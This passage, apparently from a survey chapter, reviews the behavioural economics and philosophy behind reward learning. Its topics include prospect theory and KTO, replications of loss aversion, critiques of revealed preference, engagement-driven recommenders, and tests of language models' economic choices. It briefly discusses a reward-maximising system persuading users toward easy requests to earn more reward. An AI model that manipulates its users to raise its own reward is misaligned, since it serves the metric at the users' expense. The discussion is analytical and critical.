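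Ethayarajh and colleagues also give this explanation, and they add a proof about raters who contradict one another. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to B, but the original model is 100 times as likely to write B. With β at 0.1, DPO multiplies the odds of A by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so B is still more likely. KTO moves the model towards A at each step, though the proof assumes equal weights on gains and losses, which means no loss aversion. Because KTO ignores extreme cases, it may also ignore correct labels that are hard to learn, and the researchers expect DPO to do better when the data are clean and consistent.

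Testing whether people value text as the formula describes would require a different experiment that measures how their judgments change as answers get better or worse than they expected. Ethayarajh and colleagues list this as an open question and think the value function for money is "almost certainly different" from the one for text.

### The original gambles, repeated

Kahneman and Tversky's findings about gambles have held up well. In 2020, a team put 17 of the 20 questions from the 1979 paper to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, converting the sums to current local money. Across all countries combined, people leaned the same way as the original participants on 15 of the 16 questions that had shown a clear preference in 1979. Most effects were smaller than in 1979, with 77% of the results for individual countries below the original.

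The theory rests mainly on contrasts between questions, such as the change of preference in Allais's gambles. Twelve of the 13 contrasts replicated in the pooled data, and ten replicated in every country. The contrasts that failed in some countries all concerned the reflection effect, the tendency to avoid risk when choosing between gains but seek it when choosing between losses. This effect appeared 73% of the time across its contrasts and the 19 countries. KTO's curve bends in opposite directions for gains and losses, so KTO keeps the part of prospect theory with the weakest replication record. It drops the distorted probabilities, which have a stronger record.

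Prospect theory could account for 91% of the choices in these contrasts, and expected utility for 44%. The comparison favors prospect theory, because any pattern that fits expected utility also fits some version of prospect theory. The study tested patterns in answers to hypothetical questions, not the 1992 formulas, and it did not measure how much more heavily people weigh a loss than an equal gain.

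### How large loss aversion is

The loss-aversion estimate of 2.25 came from graduate students who were not paid for their choices, yet economists still used it in simulations decades later. Gal and Rucker (2017), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that losses do not, on balance, affect people more than gains. Simonson and Kivetz (2018), in *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth*, called that conclusion overstated but welcomed the wider message.

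A much larger review supports loss aversion. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average of 1.96, with a 95% probability that the true average lies between 1.82 and 2.10. In an earlier version (2021), they reported that unpublished papers gave estimates about 0.27 lower than published ones, a modest and uncertain sign of selective publication. They also described two narrower reviews with lower averages. A review of consumers' choices between brands found 1.49 in its basic model, and a re-analysis of the raw data from 17 articles on gambles with both gains and losses found 1.31.

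An average of published estimates is only as representative as the people studied, and about half of these studies used university populations. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, surveyed 3,000 people chosen to represent the US population, with real money at stake. They offered one group of 1,000 an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. A loss-averse person should refuse this, but 60% accepted, compared with 28% of 437 students at the University of Pittsburgh. Economists who predicted the result expected 30% of the public to accept. The public did not simply like gambling, since only 39% preferred an even chance of winning $15 to a certain $5.90. From longer series of choices, Chapman and colleagues estimated that about half of Americans give losses less weight than gains.

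The gambles on offer can also affect the estimate. Walasek and Stewart (2014), in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, had people accept or reject even chances of a gain and a loss, and varied the range of amounts they saw. Their explanation was that people judge an amount by its rank among others they have met recently. If losses go up to $20 and gains up to $40, a loss of $10 is as far up its range as a gain of $20. The median estimates of loss aversion from 323 people in the first experiment were:

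| | Gains up to $20 | Gains up to $40 |
|---|---|---|
| Losses up to $20 | 1.00 | 1.79 |
| Losses up to $40 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

A laboratory experiment with 82 people and real payments gave a similar pattern, but each group had judged a different set of gambles. Quentin André and Bart de Langhe showed in *No Evidence for Loss Aversion Disappearance and Reversal in Walasek and Stewart* that the difference in estimated loss aversion vanished when they used only the gambles that all groups had seen. In a reply, *Acceptance of mixed gambles is sensitive to the range of gains*, Walasek and colleagues conceded that the original comparison was flawed, but pointed out that the groups still accepted the shared gambles at very different rates. They also randomly split each person's large set of choices in half and estimated loss aversion from each half. Someone who ranked among the most loss-averse people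 in one half could rank among the least in the other. There is therefore good evidence that the range of amounts affects which gambles people accept, but not that it changes loss aversion, which this kind of task can hardly measure for an individual.

Researchers also disputed whether loss aversion depends on the size of the stakes. In 2020, one group reported loss aversion in all five of its samples, 17,720 people in total, including for losses of a few euros. People who knew more about what they were choosing were less loss-averse, and the group interpreted this as a sign that people construct preferences as they choose.

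Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, noticed that most of the gambles in those tasks offered gains larger than the losses. In one task, people could win $100 or lose $10, $25, $50 or $100. Someone who answered at random would appear, on average, to weigh losses 3.47 times as much as gains. They got the original result when they repeated the original tasks. They then ran five studies with 2,001 people, in which the losses were balanced around the gain and appeared in random order. In the first study, half of the people accepted an even chance of winning or losing $6, and the average estimate of loss aversion was 0.92. The estimate rose to 1.16 for losses averaging $40 and 1.54 for amounts around $100. These gambles were hypothetical, but so were those in the original tasks.

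Loss aversion therefore appears in many experiments, particularly with students and larger sums, but a designer cannot assume a coefficient of 2.25 for everyone. A robot that used this value to interpret the choices of Chapman's respondents would get the direction of the bias wrong for about half of them.

### Decoys, impatience and economics experiments

The decoy effect depends strongly on how researchers present the options. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported 38 studies in *The Limits of Attraction* (2014). They could produce the effect when numbers described every attribute, as in the original questionnaire about beers and cars. It usually disappeared when people tasted a drink or judged a hotel room's quality from a photograph. In the same year, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn published 91 attempts to produce the effect, mostly with pictures or verbal descriptions. Only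 11 of the attempts gave a reliable result. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect requires people to notice that the decoy is worse and to have no strong prior preference between the other two options.

The failed replications of the decoy effect are mildly reassuring for reward learning, because a language model's answers are not pairs of numbers. But they do not rule out the effect when two answers are identical except for an obvious error, since it would then be easy to see which is worse.

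Evidence on impatience is more favourable to the original finding. Taisuke Imai, Tom Rutter and Colin Camerer (2021) combined 220 estimates of present bias, the extra weight people give to whatever happens immediately. The estimates came from 28 articles that used one method, in which people divide money or work between an earlier and a later date. People were present-biased on average, though the estimates varied widely and showed signs of modest selective reporting. The bias tended to be weaker for money than for other rewards. In one well-known such experiment, by Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger, people valued later money at about 97% of what consistent discounting would imply, which is almost no bias. The figure for work was about 90%. Evans and colleagues' diner, for whom a doughnut counted for half as much after a minute's delay, was a far more extreme case, chosen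 to illustrate their method.

Camerer and colleagues (2016) repeated 18 laboratory economics experiments that two leading journals had published between 2011 and 2014. Of the 18, 11 gave a significant result in the original direction, and the average effect was 66% of the original size. Because the experiments covered many topics, these figures suggest how far to trust a typical new result in experimental economics, but they are not a test of any of the biases that reward learning borrowed.

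### What the borrowers cited

Much of this record was available before KTO appeared in February 2024, including the 19-country replication, Gal and Rucker's review, and the first version of Brown's meta-analysis, but Ethayarajh and colleagues cite none of it. For human decision-making, they rely on three papers by Kahneman and Tversky, a 2009 field study of prospect theory, and a 1999 paper by Steve Hoeffler and Dan Ariely. They also cite the earlier uses of prospect theory in robotics and reward inference.

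Hoeffler and Ariely's paper is about how people construct stable preferences through experience. Ethayarajh and colleagues cite it as evidence that feedback is noisy, and so use research on constructed preferences to support the idea that raters make errors around a true reward.

The omission has little effect on KTO. Its users choose the weights by testing the trained model, so a better estimate of human loss aversion would not change them. The omission matters more for methods that assume a bias in order to infer what a person wants, like those Chan and colleagues tested. Evans and colleagues published in 2015, too early to cite most of the record.

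### Learning the theory from thousands of gambles

A few dozen questions can refute a theory of choice but cannot show how good a theory could be. To address this, Joshua Peterson and colleagues collected people's choices online for nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles and trained neural networks to predict them under different restrictions, as reported in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021). One network was restricted to expected utility theory but could use any utility curve. Another was restricted to the form of prospect theory but could learn both of its curves. The least restricted networks could process both gambles together.

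Prospect theory's form predicted choices better than expected utility, as it had in earlier, smaller experiments. The best predictions came from networks that let the value of one gamble depend on the other. Peterson and colleagues then built a simpler model that was nearly as accurate as these networks. It has two utility curves and two ways of weighting probabilities, and it blends them differently for different pairs of gambles. This result is hard to reconcile with any method that gives each option a single score, including prospect theory with a fixed reference point, because a gamble's score has to depend on the other gamble in the pair.

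Part of the pattern may come from how people answered online. In 2024, Tobias Thomas and colleagues found that networks trained on Peterson's data did not transfer well to choices from a laboratory study, and traced much of the difference to online participants answering more randomly.

Marcel Binz and colleagues extended the approach beyond gambles with Centaur, a model described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They further trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama language model on written records of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. For participants left out of the training data, Centaur predicted choices better than specialised psychological models in nearly every experiment. It also predicted behaviour in some experiments with new cover stories or altered tasks.

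Critics object that accurate prediction is not enough to make Centaur a model of the mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested its short-term memory and found that it could repeat up to 256 digits, while people can usually repeat about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the task descriptions with an instruction to always pick a particular option. Centaur often still gave the answers typical of the original experiments, which suggests that it had learned regularities in the data without using the task descriptions.

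In reward learning, Centaur could serve as a simulated rater or a benchmark for simpler models of choice. It would not reveal what the participants wanted, because Armstrong and Mindermann's proof applies even to an observer who can predict everything a person would do.

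## Whether choices show what people value, 1973 to 2026

A model could predict every choice a person makes without showing whether those choices are good for that person. If a shopper chose tea over coffee, economists who followed Samuelson often concluded both that the shopper preferred tea and that the shopper was better off with it. Reward learning relies on the same two inferences, since it infers a reward from people's choices and then trains a machine to deliver more of it. Critics have disputed both inferences since the 1970s.

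### Choosing against a preference

In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, the economist Amartya Sen (1973) used the prisoner's dilemma to show that people's choices may not reveal their preferences. Two prisoners decide separately whether to confess. If both confess, each serves ten years, and if neither does, each serves two. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves twenty. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does. But both may stay silent out of loyalty, each expecting the other to do the same, even though each would rather go free. By acting as if they had different preferences, they each serve two years instead of ten. An observer who inferred their preferences from their behaviour would wrongly conclude that each would rather serve two years than go free.

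Sen's later essay *Rational Fools* (1977) distinguishes two reasons for helping other people. Someone who acts to stop torture because hearing about it makes them ill acts from sympathy, and their own welfare improves when it stops. Someone who feels no worse for hearing about it but acts because they think it is wrong acts from commitment. People acting from commitment can knowingly choose what is worse for themselves, so their choices need not show what improves their welfare. Sen also thought that one ranking of options was too little to describe a person, because people rank their own preferences too. A smoker, for example, may wish they enjoyed smoking less.

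Sen argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without knowing what the person is trying to do. A polite guest leaves the last apple in the bowl but takes one when there are two. Someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but goes home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. In both cases an extra option reverses a choice between two others, as a decoy can. The guest is following a rule of manners, and the visitor has learned something about the acquaintance from the offer of cocaine. A reward model fitted to these choices would treat both people as erratic.

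### What the chooser believed

Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, objected that a choice depends on beliefs as well as preferences. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, illustrates this with Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi believing it is avocado. Anyone who infers that Sam likes wasabi will predict Sam's next meal badly. Freedman and colleagues' peanut shopper, who never noticed the cheaper pack, is a similar case.

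Hausman added that game theory needs preferences over outcomes that a player can never choose between. In a two-person game, my first move limits your options, and you then pick the outcome. To decide on my move, I need preferences among the outcomes you could pick, but I never choose among them myself, so I never reveal those preferences.

Hausman, however, disagreed with Sen about commitment. In Hausman's account, a preference is a person's overall comparison of two options, based on everything that matters to them, including moral commitments. The loyal prisoner therefore does prefer silence. This restores the link from preference to choice, given the person's beliefs, but satisfying a preference no longer has to make anyone better off.

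### Two defences

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, answered that economics makes no claims about what happens in people's heads. In their usage, "tea makes the shopper better off" means only that the shopper would choose tea. They accepted that psychology may suggest new models, but argued that brain scans cannot refute a model that is only about choices. Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, replied that standard economics does use evidence other than choices, because its theories have content that no choice procedure could reveal.

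Gul and Pesendorfer define people as better off with whatever they choose. That definition suits economists who want to forecast demand, but it is useless as a goal for a machine, because it would count users as better off when a company gets them to scroll all night.

Johanna Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) conceded more to the critics. Thoma argued that economists must know what people believe they are choosing between, but need not know their motives. In one example, a person drinks coffee on most days for the taste but tea before an important meeting to stay calm. The choices look inconsistent until the economist describes the options in more detail, as coffee with a meeting ahead, coffee without one, and so on. Thoma's rule is to include a feature in the description whenever the person's belief about whether it is present would change the choice.

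Beck objects that this brings motives back under another name, because the features that change a choice are the ones the person's motives respond to. Beck also considers an economist who sees the coffee drinker only on days without meetings. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea fits all those choices, but it is wrong about the person and fails to predict the choice on a day with a meeting. Reward learning has the same problem when a learned reward is used in a new environment.

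The argument is still unsettled. In *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, Vredenburgh (2020) argues that the revealed preference approach can explain choices by unifying them, without naming their causes. The philosopher Guala treats preferences as dispositions that depend on beliefs and may have many causes. In *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, Hédoin (2016) finds that the modern theory partly escapes Sen's objections, but that they still apply outside consumer choice and markets. Advice from a chatbot on a career or a quarrel is well outside both, so on this reading Sen's objections apply to it.

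### Welfare when choices conflict

Behavioural experiments also made the second step harder. In one experiment by Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who were given the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. Both groups went home with either a mug or money, so the two tasks differed only in how the experimenters described them.

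Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed in 2009 to keep choice as the basis of welfare but to draw fewer conclusions from it. Under their rule, x is better than y for a person only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the framing. Someone who would behave like the median student in both groups is better off with the mug than with $3, and better off with $8 than with the mug. The rule does not rank the mug against $5, because that choice depends on the framing. Economists can reduce such gaps in the ranking by discarding choices when there is evidence that people misunderstood their options.

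Other behavioural economists wanted a complete answer and tried to work out what people would choose without their biases. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) says this work pictures a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The shell causes mistakes, and the economist's task is to find out what the agent inside wants. Thaler and Cass Sunstein, for example, describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

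Infante and colleagues object that nobody has explained how the inner agent reasons, or why its reasoning would produce one consistent set of preferences. They cite an experiment in which workers picked a free snack for the following week. Workers were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack, such as a Mars bar rather than an apple, if they decided in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier. The time of day when they decide is a poor reason to want a different snack a week later, so the choices are inconsistent. But the inconsistency does not show which choice was the mistake. Perfect attention would not show this either, since someone can know everything about a Mars bar and still find it more tempting when hungry.

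They accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial. Households often fail to pick the cheapest of several tariffs for identical energy, and it is safe to assume they would rather pay less. Unlike mugs and snacks, these tariffs can be ranked objectively, by price.

### Whether the objection reaches reward learning

The same distinction divides the work on inferring rewards from biased behaviour. Hong and colleagues' Lunar Lander players misjudged gravity and crashed, although they clearly wanted to land. Their case is like the energy tariffs. Kwon and colleagues' robot only had to predict which cup its partner would want, which it could do without determining whether caution is a mistake.

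The objection does apply to Evans and colleagues' account of Alice, which treats her stop for a doughnut on the way to the café as a lapse. Infante and colleagues would ask why her earlier plan expresses what she wants and her decision at the shop door does not. Beth's detour is better evidence of what she wants, because she acts to prevent the later choice and so favors the earlier plan herself. But she decides on the detour while she is still away from the shop, and at its door she might regret it.

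Armstrong and Mindermann's proof is compatible with people having true preferences that an observer can find only by making normative assumptions. If Infante and colleagues are right, such preferences may not exist, and the observer would be creating them by making those assumptions. Bernheim and Rangel's rule suggests a more modest design, in which a machine acts on rankings that hold in every context and leaves the person to decide where rankings differ between contexts. This machine would be less useful than one that always has an answer, but it would not need to guess which of the conflicting rankings reflects the person's true preference.

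### Engagement and considered wishes

The critique reached AI in a practical form through recommender systems, the programs that choose what to show people on social media. These systems learn from clicks, replies and viewing time, so they apply revealed preference on a large scale. In 2022 Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan published a model of what can go wrong even if a platform's only goal is to make its users happy. In the model, the platform observes only how much people use it. Each user has an impulsive side, which keeps scrolling when the next post is tempting, and a considered side, which decides whether the app is worth opening.

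A simplified example shows the problem. Suppose every post takes a minute, and the considered side values that minute at 1. The first ten posts are worth 3 each and the rest are worth nothing. From the tenth post on, there is a fixed probability after each post that the user views another on impulse. If that probability is 80%, the user views four extra posts on average.

| Version of the app | Posts viewed | Gain to the considered side |
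|---|---|---|
| Ten useful posts, 80% pull | 14 | 16 |
| Twelve useful posts, 80% pull | 16 | 20 |
| Ten useful posts, 86% pull | 16 | 14 |
| Ten useful posts, 95% pull | 29 | 1 |
| Ten useful posts, 96% pull | 0 | 0 |

The second and third versions raise use by the same amount, but one helps the user and the other harms them. In the last row, a session would do the user more harm than good, so the considered side deletes the app. If a platform increases the pull step by step, use will climb steadily and then collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues show more generally that the effect of rising engagement on welfare depends on which features of the content are changing.

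Smitha Milli and colleagues compared engagement with stated wishes on Twitter in February 2023. For 806 users, they collected the tweets that Twitter's algorithm put at the top of the feed and the most recent tweets from accounts each user followed, then asked the users about both. Of the political tweets the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% of those in the chronological feed. Users did not prefer the algorithm's political tweets, although they slightly preferred its selection overall.

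Engagement was therefore a poor guide to which political tweets people said they wanted, though it was not worthless in general. The comparison doesn't show which measure better reflects people's welfare, since people give up nothing by stating a preference not to see angry tweets. Re-ranking tweets by users' answers reduced anger and hostility but also risked reinforcing echo chambers.

### Norms for a role

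Micah Carroll, who worked on the Twitter experiment, also co-wrote the broadest attack on preferences in AI. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, identify four claims behind most work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values:

- People's behaviour roughly maximises a utility function.
- A rational agent maximises expected utility, and designers should hold AI systems to that standard.
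- A system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences.
- A system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

Against the first claim, they argue that some values have no common scale. A person may have to choose between poverty in a democracy and comfort in a country without political freedom, and find neither option better. This is different from finding them equally good, because then an extra $10 a year in the second country would make it the better option. A reward model cannot represent this difference. If raters split evenly between two answers, the logit rule gives both the same reward, and any small improvement to one gives it a higher reward than the other.

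They also argue that people construct preferences out of reasons and values. In their model, a person first evaluates the options by several separate standards, such as honesty and kindness, then weighs these against one another as far as the situation allows before deciding. Learning these standards, rather than only the final preferences, would let a system infer how someone would judge an unfamiliar case without having to guess.

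Some of their remedies remain close to what they criticise. They recommend accounting for human error with resource-rational models, in which mistakes save effort, and link preferences to how people would act if more thoughtful and better informed. Such a person would be very like the inner rational agent. They also present random-utility models as an alternative to the Boltzmann rule, although the Boltzmann rule is itself a random-utility model with Gumbel noise.

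Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mainly propose that a system should aim to follow norms suited to its role, rather than to satisfy preferences. A general assistant should behave as a good assistant would, which includes admitting uncertainty about what the user values, helping with hard choices without pretending to know the answer, and refusing to harm others. They think current training already does something like this. When Ouyang and colleagues' raters judged which answer was more truthful or harmless, they were applying a standard, not reporting what they would enjoy, so a program can learn the standard from their choices.

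The distinction affects how to combine people's answers. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes stories copied from copyrighted books. Counting everyone's answer equally is reasonable for finding out what people would enjoy. But for working out what the chatbot should do, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not reject reward learning altogether. For tasks such as planning a trip or solving homework problems, people can usually weigh cost, time and quality, and a single score does little harm. The danger grows when a system operates across many contexts and adds up its rewards from all of them. If easy requests earn 0.9 and hard ones 0.4, the system gets more reward by persuading its user to ask for easy things. A system could avoid this incentive if it ranked outcomes only when they involved the same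 sequence of requests and had no preference between different sequences. They say it is unclear how to build such a system at scale.

### How common the assumption is

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tried to measure how far the field relies on preferences. They read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and answered a fixed list of questions about each, with two annotators per paper:

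| What the papers do | Share of papers | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Treat values as measurable | 90% | 89% |
| Use utility maximisation | 87% | 84% |
| Let preferences stand in for values | 82% | 86% |
| Leave "values" undefined | 79% | 75% |
| Describe values thinly, without social context | 66% | 53% |
| Treat values as unchanging | 53% | 51% |

The shares in the top rows are fairly reliable, but annotators agreed so rarely on the last two questions that those shares mean little. Smart and colleagues report average agreement of around 85%, but the figures they list for 15 questions average 70%.

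The sample also favours their conclusion. They began with four well-known papers, including those by Christiano's and Ouyang's teams, and collected work that cited them. All four are about learning from human feedback, so it is unsurprising that the papers citing them use preferences. The survey shows that researchers in this branch seldom say what they mean by values, but it does not show that every approach to alignment has the same gap.

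Smart and colleagues attribute RLHF's assumptions to revealed preference theory. Raters' answers are stated preferences, not revealed ones, but Sen's and Hausman's objections still apply because a rater can also answer out of commitment or because of a false belief.

### What norms would have to replace

Defenders of preferences can reply that researchers can collect comparisons from thousands of people, check whether those people agree, and test whether a model predicts the next choice. Data on what a good assistant would do must also come from asking people, whose judgments differ. A programmer would probably fit those judgments with the logit rule. Changing the question from "which do you prefer?" to "which is more honest?" changes what the scores stand for, but it doesn't change the Borda count, the noise assumption or the effect of near copies.

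Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept part of this. They say society will have to decide collectively on the norms for assistants, and they point to early methods for eliciting principles from the public. Their proposal is strongest where people agree more about a role than about outcomes. Two patients may want opposite treatments and still agree that a doctor should explain the risks. On abortion or assisted dying, people also disagree about the doctor's role, so a shared norm is no easier to find than a shared preference.

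Hausman's definition also answers the complaint that preferences are selfish. If a preference is an overall comparison that includes a person's moral commitments, then preferences reflect norms, among other things. But a designer who adopts this definition must collect preferences of that kind, and a click or a quick choice between two answers is unlikely to reflect everything a person cares about.

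### The part that can be tested

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat showed how to test whether a finite list of purchases could have come from someone maximising a utility function. This part of revealed preference theory does not depend on whether choices show what people value. The test establishes only whether such a function exists, so a researcher can run it before fitting any model.

Suppose apples cost $1 and bananas $2 on Monday, and a shopper buys one apple and two bananas for $5. On Tuesday the prices are reversed, and the shopper buys two apples and one banana, again for $5. On each day, the other day's basket would have cost only $4, so the shopper chose each basket over the other when both were affordable. No utility function that always rises with more fruit can explain both choices. If the shopper had instead bought two of the cheaper fruit and one of the other each day, each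 basket would have cost $4 and the other day's basket $5, so the choices would not conflict.

The general condition forbids longer cycles of the same kind. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, gives Afriat's equivalent version, which a computer can check by linear programming. It looks for a utility level φ and a positive number λ for every purchase, so that for any two purchases k and s

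φ(s) ≤ φ(k) + λ(k) × (cost of s at k's prices − cost of k at k's prices).

In the inconsistent example, this requires φ(Tuesday) ≤ φ(Monday) − λ(Monday) and φ(Monday) ≤ φ(Tuesday) − λ(Tuesday). Adding these inequalities gives 0 ≤ −λ(Monday) − λ(Tuesday), which is impossible when both λs are positive. When a solution exists, the right-hand sides also give a utility function. The utility of a new basket is the smallest value of φ(k) + λ(k) × (the new basket's cost at k's prices − the cost of k) across all past purchases k.

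Economists also measure how inconsistent a shopper's choices are. Afriat's efficiency index is the largest share of each budget that an analyst can treat as available without the shopper's choices contradicting each other. A score of 1 means full consistency. In the fruit example the index is 0.8, because the rejected baskets cost $4 out of $5.

Krishnamurthy uses the test for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) on radar. A drone varies its movements, which serve as prices, and records how an enemy radar responds. If the responses pass the test, the radar is behaving as if it maximised a utility, and the analyst can estimate the set of utility functions that would explain them. Standard IRL assumes that behaviour is optimal or nearly so, whereas this method tests for that first. Its conclusions are also weaker, because the utilities are ordinal and many functions fit. Krishnamurthy gives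 versions for noisy observations and for several coordinating radars, and shows how a radar could hide its aims by deliberately responding a little worse than it could.

A person with a steady addiction can pass the test with a perfect score, so passing does not show that the choices are good for anyone. A person can also fail without being irrational, as Sen's polite guest does. Buying more of the more expensive fruit makes sense if the fruit buyer judges quality by price.

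### Language models as choosers

By 2026 language models were making purchases and bookings for people, and economists had begun to test the models' choices. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) gave models 240 choices between two hotel rooms and told them to decide for a user who relied on them completely. The rooms differed in price, view, floor and other features, which the researchers took from an earlier study of guests at a Hong Kong hotel. They then fitted McFadden's logit model to the choices. If a harbour view adds 0.6 to a room's utility and every extra HK$100 subtracts 0.2, the language model will pay up to HK$300 more for the view.

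Reusens and colleagues report results for three models, from Meta, OpenAI and Google, whose choices generally implied that they would pay more than the human guests. Telling the models that the user was a student, or had chosen cheap rooms before, lowered the implied amounts, and describing a business traveller raised them. The researchers dropped four smaller models because their choices made no economic sense. Some always picked the first room, and others seemed to favour higher prices. The results therefore cover only models selected because a logit model could fit their choices.

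Researchers have tested language models for consistency since at least 2023, when Yiting Chen and colleagues gave ChatGPT budgets to divide. Reusens and colleagues note in the hotel study that ChatGPT's decisions were more coherent than those of human participants. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026), a short review, adds that such signs of rationality depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. It also cites evidence that language models are more easily nudged than people.

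Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, ran a wider set of tests on twelve models. In a typical question, the model had to choose between an investment with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 12% and 20%, by replying with a single letter. A language model picks its next word by the logit rule, using internal scores called logits. McFadden had to infer such scores from choices, but Buchanan and Foster could read them directly for models with public weights.

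The models almost never preferred an investment that was worse on both measures, and their rankings were almost perfectly transitive. They were much less consistent when only the presentation changed. Moving an option to another place on the list changed its score, and adding a clearly inferior third option changed the strength of preference between the other two. The logit rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) as long as the scores stay fixed. The scores changed here because a longer list is a different prompt, and the model computes new scores for every option in it. The ranking usually stayed the same, so the instability changed the choice only when two options were nearly equal.

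All twelve models were averse to risk, but to different degrees. In a common formula, an investment's value is its expected return minus γ/2 times its variance, and a chooser prefers the second investment above if γ is less than about 4.7. Two users who gave the same vague instruction to different companies' models could therefore end up with different portfolios, and a model that is consistent about risk could still take much more of it than its user would. The models answered with one letter and no reasoning, and they might choose differently if they worked through the problem first. Buchanan and Foster also trained one open model towards preset levels of risk aversion, and its choices matched the targets closely.
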